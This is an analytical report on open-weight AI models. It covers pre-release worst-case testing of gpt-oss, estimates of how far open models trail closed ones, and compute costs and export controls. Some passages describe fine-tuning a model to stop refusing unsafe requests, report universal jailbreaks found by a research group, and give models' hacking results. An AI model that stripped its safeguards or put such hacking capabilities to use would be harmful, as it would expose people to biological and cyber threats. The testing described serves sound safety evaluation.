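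Hacking may be an especially bad subject for filtering because it overlaps so much with programming and software security. In their review, Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate hacking from these subjects. They are more confident about removing whole fields of science, though O'Brien and Casper helped write both the review and the most favourable experiment.

### Testing the worst case before release

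Others can alter an open model, so testing only the released version reveals little about its dangers. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore modified it as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They did not release any of these versions.

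With its safety training removed, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored above the human expert baseline. But that version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and about as well as o3 on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio.

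OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology covers models that give novices real help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the altered versions were also below that level.

Training for hacking hardly helped. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the contest problems for professionals. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts offline, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

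OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe enough to release, but it published more than its competitors. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported tests of this kind before release. They put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month in 2026, by which time it would have been far too late to correct any mistake in the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessments of open models should include malicious further training.

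### Added risk and total risk

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the same level. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one model doesn't stop them, and it keeps everyone else from using it. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not train the other models for biology in the same way and so probably underestimated them.

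The argument holds for a single release but doesn't limit a series of them. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that many small advances could take open models to a dangerous level without any one release standing out. In Moonshot's test, for example, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, so even the full-strength version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 90.5%, would have added only about five points. The next developer could then have measured its own model against 90.5%. Moonshot avoided raising that baseline by releasing a weaker version, but its own open models still went from 33.3% to 81% in about three months.

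Total risk has also changed quickly. In August 2025, none of OpenAI's versions of gpt-oss could get through a simulated network unaided. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The networks were different, so the results are only roughly comparable.

A test before release also measures only what people can get out of a model at the time. Better software for running models, or better training methods, may later get more out of the same weights. Closed models have flaws too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can test it again after release and act on the results.

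Defenders benefit too. Those who need to analyse an attack may well find a model useless if it refuses to help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

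## How many months it takes others to catch up

The usual measure of catching up is the lag from when a closed model first reaches a given test score to when someone publishes the weights of a model that scores as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag for major releases since 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale.

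Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. The first closed model on public sale to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. Amazon released an open model called Ergo on 1 December, but it scored only 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

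A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day of its release. If a better open model appears on 3 January 2027, the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro will have grown from 64 days to 124 over 60 days, averaging 94. Raschka's figures of roughly two to six months are for the day of release. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, which gives a longer lag for the same models.

### Looking back and looking ahead

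A lag of 93 days means that the best open model on 3 December was about as good as a closed model from 1 September. It doesn't predict how long open models will take to match the best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

The time by which open models lag closed ones equals the time they need to catch up only if progress is steady. If both gain 5 points a month and open models trail by 15 points, open models are three months behind and need three months to reach today's best closed score. Now suppose a closed developer releases a model 30 points better than the last one. Open models then trail by 45 points and need nine months to reach the new model. Their lag that day is still three months, because their score still matches what closed models achieved three months earlier. The lag starts to grow only three months later, when open models pass the old closed record.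 It then grows by a day every day until they match the new model, when it reaches nine months.

Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than earlier ones. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability that month. It warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

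In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) forecast how long Chinese models would take to match Mythos Preview. In July, the analyst extended the trend in Chinese models' scores on Epoch AI's general index to 161, the analyst's estimate for Mythos Preview. On that trend, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The trend for Moonshot's models alone was steeper and would reach 161 in late December 2026.

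The forecast may turn out too slow. The analyst put Claude Fable 5 at 160, almost level with Mythos Preview. In November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 on Raschka's index. But that index is different from the analyst's, and a model can be months further behind on one index than on another.

### The estimates side by side

Estimates of the lag run from about two months to ten. Some cover general ability and others only hacking.

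CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models. According to Digital Today, CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in five areas, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

Another comparison, from about May 2026, measured how long after a closed model first passed a score threshold, such as 40% or 45%, an open model passed it on each of 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

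AISI's range of four to seven months for hacking comes from two tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On long attacks against simulated company networks, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second test less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

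For October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of hacking tests. The newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model on those tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | What counts as catching up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models since 2023 | No statistically significant difference | 3 months |
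| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026 | Closed model not significantly better | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Within one point | 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed models since 2024 | Equal or higher score | 2 to 6 months at release |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Similar overall ability | 8 months |
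| Public benchmarks, about May 2026 | Open and closed models | Passing the same threshold | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, about May 2026 | Open and closed models | Passing the same threshold | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, open and closed models | Similar results | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open and closed models | Similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 and closed models | Similar score on the hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

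Two further estimates fall within this range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a September 2026 Mozilla report. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found open models 5.7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. Lyptus rates models by how long the hardest tasks they can handle would take a human, and that length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long, or about an hour and a half when the best closed models could handle about three hours.

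### When two scores count as equal

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. Index scores are uncertain by a few points, which can take months to gain at the pace of recent years.

In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if the difference between their scores could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as a match, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. On the same index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model when it came out in July 2024. Raschka, who uses a different index and requires an equal or higher score, puts the Llama model 71 days behind.

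In May 2026 Epoch AI redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model that is probably somewhat worse can pass this test. When Epoch AI required the open model's original score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. This change of rule made more difference than the apparent change from three months in October to four in May. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the October figure was 1.1 to 5.3 months.

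The seven-month figure for Chinese models is based on yet another rule, which treats models within one point of each other as equal. It also excludes Llama and other American open models, which were among the best in 2023 and 2024. By December 2026, the best American open model had fallen about three months behind the best Chinese one, according to Raschka's figures.

### One model, five lags

The choice of test matters even more. American officials and executives had been relying on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Depending on the test, though, Kimi K3 was anywhere from level with the best closed models to more than seven months behind them.

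| Test | Lag of Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arena, users' votes on web page design | None (ranked first) |
| Artificial Analysis, index of current models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis, index for comparison over time | 3.1 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | More than 7 months |

The 3.1-month lag is measured to the day Moonshot released the weights, and the other lags to the announcement on 16 July. Most of the figures come from scaling01, who also tallied the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot's list had no tests of hacking or advanced mathematics, and 24 of the 35 were about images or working as an agent.

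Artificial Analysis averages its benchmarks with fixed weights, and in July 2026 more than half the weight of its main index was on agent tasks and short programming problems. Moonshot had concentrated on those skills. Epoch AI instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates good models from better ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

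where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%), and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Take two models with abilities of 150 and 160, and set a at 0.1. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 they score 88% and 95%, which looks like a close race. On a hard one with a difficulty of 160 they score 27% and 50%. An index dominated by benchmarks that most good models have nearly mastered will therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

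Epoch AI's method also leaves considerable uncertainty. Its preliminary score for Kimi K3 was 155.5, with a range of 153.9 to 158.2. Closed models first reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

The same happens within a single subject, such as hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's reported results. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, scoring 84.5% to 83.8%. At writing working attacks, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on one test and completed 130 tasks to 247 on another. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five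 months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is right in that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, though not necessarily as often.

### Public questions and private ones

Training on problems like those in a public benchmark, or on the questions themselves, raises a model's score more than its general ability. All developers do this to some extent, but the longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open-model developers do it more. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short for the same reason.

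But the private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service, so they run the open model through another company, which may have set it up badly. Some of the benchmarks were also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, for example, which could have helped closed models reach a given score early. The true lag in general ability is probably somewhere between the public and private figures.

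Practical use is harder to measure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis admits that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on the firm's own selection of tests. Its staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, which they attribute partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model.

### Models that nobody outside can use

All of these estimates count from the date when the public, or at least some customers, could first use a closed model, but its developer has it earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, making it available only to selected organisations, and on 9 June began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. An open model that matched Mythos Preview on 4 November would be about eight months behind counting from February,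 seven from April and five from June.

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a shorter gap of 114 days between the end of Mythos Preview's training and the release of Fable 5, so they doubt that extra safety testing explains why open models have caught up faster. Open developers also take some time to post a model after finishing it. If they take one month and a closed developer takes four, the lag between finished models is three months longer than the lag between releases.

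The choice of starting date depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants to know when criminals could get a capability without safeguards should count from the day defenders first had it. The dates on which laboratories finished training would be better for comparing their skill, but companies rarely publish them.

### The lag since 2023

Open models took 14 months to match GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, from March 2023 to May 2024. Two months later, Llama 3.1 405B roughly caught up with the best closed models. The gap opened again in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 matched that version's score 130 days later. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew.

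Cloutier and colleagues divide the period into eras, each beginning when a closed laboratory finds something new. They chose different tests for each era and measured how long open models took to match that era's first leading closed model. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting from its release in March 2023, and 8.5 months to match o1. In the agent era that followed, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

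The pattern rests on three eras, and in the latest one the time fell by 29% to 44%, rather than by half. It also depends heavily on their choice of tests. On those tests, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, but by Epoch AI's measure an open model had matched GPT-4, a much stronger model, two months earlier. R1 also did not match o1 on their tests until DeepSeek updated it in May 2025.

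Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend since 2024. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The most recent, Ergo's, was the longest at 175 days. Hacking is the only area where the same testers found that the lag had clearly shortened, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Barry found a lag of 6–7 months in October, which could mean that closed models had pulled ahead again after Mythos Preview, but the two groups used different tests.

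Most of the narrowing had happened by early 2025. Since then, the lag in general ability has varied between roughly two and eight months.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even compressed to 1.4 terabytes, it would fill the memory of about 58 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier (*Open-weight models*). Google's Gemma 3, for example, has 27 billion weights, which take up about 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each and fit on one good gaming card. Google released it in March 2025, and it scored 130.7 on Epoch AI's index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of June 2024, scored 130.0, so Gemma 3 was almost nine months behind, though either score could be off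 by a few points.

Narrow skills can reach small machines sooner. DeepSeek's phone-sized distilled model beat GPT-4o at mathematics eight months after GPT-4o came out.

Even open models that need a data centre are often cheap to use. AISI found that, at advertised prices, tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time cost $0.28 each with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. An attacker or business that needs only last winter's abilities would save about 98% by waiting five months.

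## Computing power as the remaining barrier

Building a new model, rather than just running someone else's, takes chips for experiments, for the final training run and for answering users. A published recipe makes some of the experiments unnecessary but does very little to reduce the computing power needed for the other two.

### Where the computing goes

Epoch AI reports that AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments. An idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes before a large training run. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, for example, as essentially an enlarged version of Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights that Moonshot released the year before. K3 has 58 times as many weights. A company that copies K3's published design can skip the search for it but still has to find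 out how the design behaves with its own data and machines.

The cost of the final run is easier to estimate, because several developers of open models have disclosed their chip-hours. Most of the figures below come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The last column applies a rent of $2 per chip-hour to every model, which is probably too low for the newer chips.

| Model | Weights | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
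|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus | 70 billion | About 6 million | About $12 million |

Reinforcement learning adds less to the cost of training a model than one might expect. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on that stage of its M1 model, using 512 chips for three weeks.

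Serving users can take more computing than training did. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula 6 × weights per token × training tokens, its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, at two operations each. If a service running K3 had 100 million daily users who each received 10,000 tokens, it would need about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day. In 16 days it would do as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. Developers who publish their weights avoid part of this computing, since other companies then run the model on their own machines.

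The leading companies pay for all three at once. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates a training cost of $5.576 million, assuming chips rented at $2 an hour. This covers 2,664,000 chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the later stages. In January 2025 many people read the figure as the full price of building a model like DeepSeek's, which the report never claimed.

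The sum multiplies hours by rent, so it leaves out salaries and the price of the machines, as well as the earlier research that DeepSeek openly excluded. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost $61 million to buy. The 5,000 hours for the later stages also understate the cost, because V3 learned some of its reasoning in those stages from the outputs of a model in the R1 series, and the sum doesn't include the cost of training that model.

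The $5.6 million figure is credible as the cost of the final run. Over the reported hours, V3's pre-training would require about 340 trillion operations a second from each chip, well within the chips' capacity. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. It concluded that the company had not escaped the usual relation between a model's size and its cost.

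DeepSeek later reported a further $294,000 for R1, which brings the total for V3 and R1 to about $5.9 million. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions that the team first tried the method on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips, but gives no cost for that work.

Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Cottier estimated that the whole GPT-3 project cost about four times as much as the final run, and the same ratio would put V3 at about $23 million. The highest estimates make sense only if they include hardware that DeepSeek later used for other models. DeepSeek therefore probably spent tens of millions on V3, which is much less than its American rivals spent on their largest models but several times the headline figure.

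### Three ways to catch up with fewer chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asked in an April 2026 essay whether a laboratory with so much less to spend can make up the difference by using its chips more efficiently. To narrow the gap, an efficiency gain has to help the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both train twice as efficiently.

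A laboratory with few chips could invent better methods than its rivals. DeepSeek has invented some, including the GRPO algorithm and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Scarcity may encourage bold ideas, because a failed small run wastes less computing power than a failed large one. Epoch AI still expects the richer laboratories to invent more, because testing ideas takes chips and the best-funded companies also pay researchers the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs. The transformer, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its computing power, and the reasoning model all came from Google or OpenAI.

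Copying other people's inventions has a better record. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, so DeepSeek came close to o1 with about a tenth of the computing. But richer laboratories may copy faster. Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the o1 method within about two weeks of its announcement. Economists also estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, but that benefit seems unlikely to replace nine-tenths of a computing budget.

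Distillation is the only one of these methods that clearly favours whoever is behind, and Epoch AI thinks it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. Epoch AI adds that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn that conclusion.

### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Training a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why falling costs do not necessarily let everybody catch up.

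They write a model's performance p as

p = f(h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, h turns money into operations, and f turns operations into performance. Better chips improve h, and better algorithms and data improve f. Either improvement has two consequences. Somebody with a fixed target can reach it for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Somebody with a fixed budget can reach a higher target, which they call the performance effect. The richest developer gets the performance effect too, so it reaches each new ability first. A mid-sized company follows and eventually an individual does, but by then the leader has moved on.

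According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows 1.49 times a year, and the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these roughly account for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The gain from better algorithms and data is much less certain. An influential 2024 study put it at 3 times a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

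Suppose a leading model costs $100 million to train today. If algorithms and data improve threefold a year, the cost of repeating the training falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49 = 4.5 a year. If they improve tenfold, it falls by a factor of 14.9.

| Years from now | Cost of repeating today's model, at 3× | Cost of repeating today's model, at 10× | Cost of that year's leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
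| 1 | $22 million | $6.7 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $450,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $30,000 | $4.3 billion |

The $30,000 figure at the bottom is somewhat doubtful. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar architecture. Much of the gain probably came from better training data, including text written by stronger models that someone had to build first.

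Small developers may also gain less than average from new techniques. One experiment compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at different scales. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing to do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale, which offer little to a hobbyist.

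Pilz and colleagues also describe how the leaders' advantage could end. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and others caught up because further spending brought no improvement anyone needed. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts something similar for AI in general. It argues that each extra dollar of training buys less improvement than the last, so "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. That may be right for reading digits and sorting email, but it is a poor description of 2026, when Anthropic was quadrupling its computing budget each year and customers were paying for the result.

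### How many months a tenfold gap is worth

A gap in computing can be converted into a lag in time. Multiply training compute by the efficiency of algorithms and data to get "effective compute". If a leader's compute grows c times a year and efficiency grows e times, its effective compute grows c × e times. A follower with the same methods but G times less compute is where the leader was this many months ago:

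lag = 12 × ln(G) / ln(c × e)

With c at 5 and e at 10, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, so a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 12 × 2.30 / 3.91 = 7.1 months. Conversely, a lag of four months implies a gap of 50^(4/12), or about 3.7 times.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Lag from a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 10.2 months | 2.5× |
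| 10× | 50× | 7.1 months | 3.7× |
| 20× | 100× | 6.0 months | 4.6× |

If the estimate that open models trail the leaders by four months is right, they perform as though their developers had a quarter to two-fifths of the leaders' compute. The poorer of those developers actually have a tenth or less.

As long as more compute always improves scores, the follower's lag in months does not depend on how much it improves them. Diminishing returns therefore don't shorten the lag, but they do narrow the quality gap between the two models. The lag then matters less, and on tests that count near-ties as equal, the follower appears to catch up sooner than it does.

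### Why the measured lag is shorter

Some of the discrepancy comes from how the gap is measured. Epoch AI describes the same gap as four months or as 8 points on its general index. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is nearly seven months of average progress. In the middle row of the table, seven months implies a gap of almost ten times, which eliminates the discrepancy.

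The efficiency figure may also be too low for followers, who can adopt what the leaders and other followers have already worked out instead of slowly inventing better methods themselves. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, measured how fast the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, it tracked the training run that used the least computing power. The amount needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. The post forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. At a factor of 20, a follower could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power in about nine months.

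That figure already includes distillation, so counting it again would be a mistake. If distillation were counted separately, a threefold reduction in compute would cut a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold, which corresponds to a lag of 3.7 months in the middle row. That is very close to the measured lag, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be luck.

Chinese laboratories also share their research. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes many companies building on one another's published methods, whereas researchers in Silicon Valley trade secrets with friends after work. If five laboratories each run different experiments and publish the results, each benefits from all five research budgets. Lambert had expected the American companies' much greater resources to open a wider gap. He found that the gap was holding at about six months, and thought it would most likely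 stay between six and nine.

The leaders also spend a lot of their budgets on serving customers, which leaves fewer chips for training the next model. Demand has been growing faster than they can add machines. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in demand for tokens at about 10 times a year and growth in supply at 3 to 4 times.

Comparing only models on sale understates the lag, because the leaders' unreleased models are further ahead. Even after adding this extra lead, the lags measured in late 2026 are about what a tenfold difference in computing power should produce, so computing power still matters despite the followers' efficiency.

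### Chips, export controls and rented machines

American export controls are meant to keep the gap wide, but they act slowly because chips sold before a ban keep working. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that the United States banned from sale to China in 2023. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's chips before the ban. MiniMax used H800s for M1, and Baidu used about 2,000 of them for ERNIE 4.5.

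A fixed stock of chips falls behind quickly, however. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year and a follower's doesn't grow at all, a tenfold gap becomes fiftyfold after a year, and by the formula the lag grows from about seven months to twelve. The lag has not widened like that so far. Kimi K3 has four times as many weights as V3 and uses almost three times as many for each token, so Moonshot must have obtained a good deal of computing power.

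Epoch AI lists the likely sources of computing power as smuggled chips, rented time in other companies' data centres and Chinese-made chips. Nobody publishes reliable figures on smuggling. It is easier to see how renting could provide computing power, because Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing belongs to companies outside the top laboratories, which may be willing to sell time on it. But Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' share to rise within a few years, and a shortage of capacity would leave less for others to rent.

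As of April 2026, China was still behind in making its own AI chips. Epoch AI thought the gap in capabilities was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It was much less sure about the years after that, partly because China's latest five-year plan showed signs of a bigger push. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Zhipu is under export controls, which gives it reasons to sound pessimistic, but it also released some of the strongest open models of the year. The annual defence bill may soon tighten the controls further.

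The leaders' next data centres are already under construction. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit. In under two hours it can supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used to train V3. Meta expects to have a site equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A data centre on this scale takes about two years to build, so a rival that broke ground in December 2026 would switch it on around the start of 2029.

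Developers can train a model across several sites. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The leading developers could reach that limit by 2027, after which they must use more chips at once, if necessary in different places. Google already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro at more than one site, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

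The difficulty in training a model across several sites is the connection between them. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips works out its own corrections to the weights, and the groups exchange and average them after every training step. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 5.6 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second between two data centres carries that in about seven and a half minutes, while a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes over five days. Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so a company without a giant site, or a government trying to stay under a limit on large sites, can train across several medium-sized ones. Volunteers with gaming computers could train much smaller models, but a frontier model is far out of their reach.

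### Running a model of 2.8 trillion weights

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs hardware that can run it, and the model takes up 1.56 terabytes even in the compact form Moonshot published. It uses under 4% of its weights for any one token, but the weights it needs change from token to token, so in practice all of them have to sit in fast memory. The model's documentation, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). Lambda, which rents out such chips, runs one copy on 16. vLLM, a free program for running language models, can run the model on two H200 machines, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026). Its developers have also checked the model on a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

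At a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, about $1,150 a day or $420,000 a year. Any medium-sized company could afford to run the model, and a criminal gang could afford to run it for a week. Almost no individual could, so individuals would instead buy tokens from a company that shares one copy among many users.

The computing power needed to run models is falling too. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot changed 24 of the 93 main layers so that each new token uses at most 2,048 selected earlier positions instead of the whole text, which is about 500 times fewer at the full length of about a million tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, across the industry, better algorithms alone make running a model of a given ability about 3 times more efficient each year.

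### Which abilities stay scarce

Computing power only delays the spread of an ability that requires a fixed level of model performance. The price of training a model as good as today's best falls by a factor of somewhere between 4 and 15 a year, and once someone publishes the weights of a suitable model, others no longer have to pay to train one. Finding exploitable flaws in software is turning out to be such an ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

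Computing power was never a barrier to some abilities. The Washington group trained RoseTTAFold in four weeks on 64 chips, using about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, some 225 times less than GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools could help someone design a weapon without a large computer. Controls on chips would do little to limit such tools.

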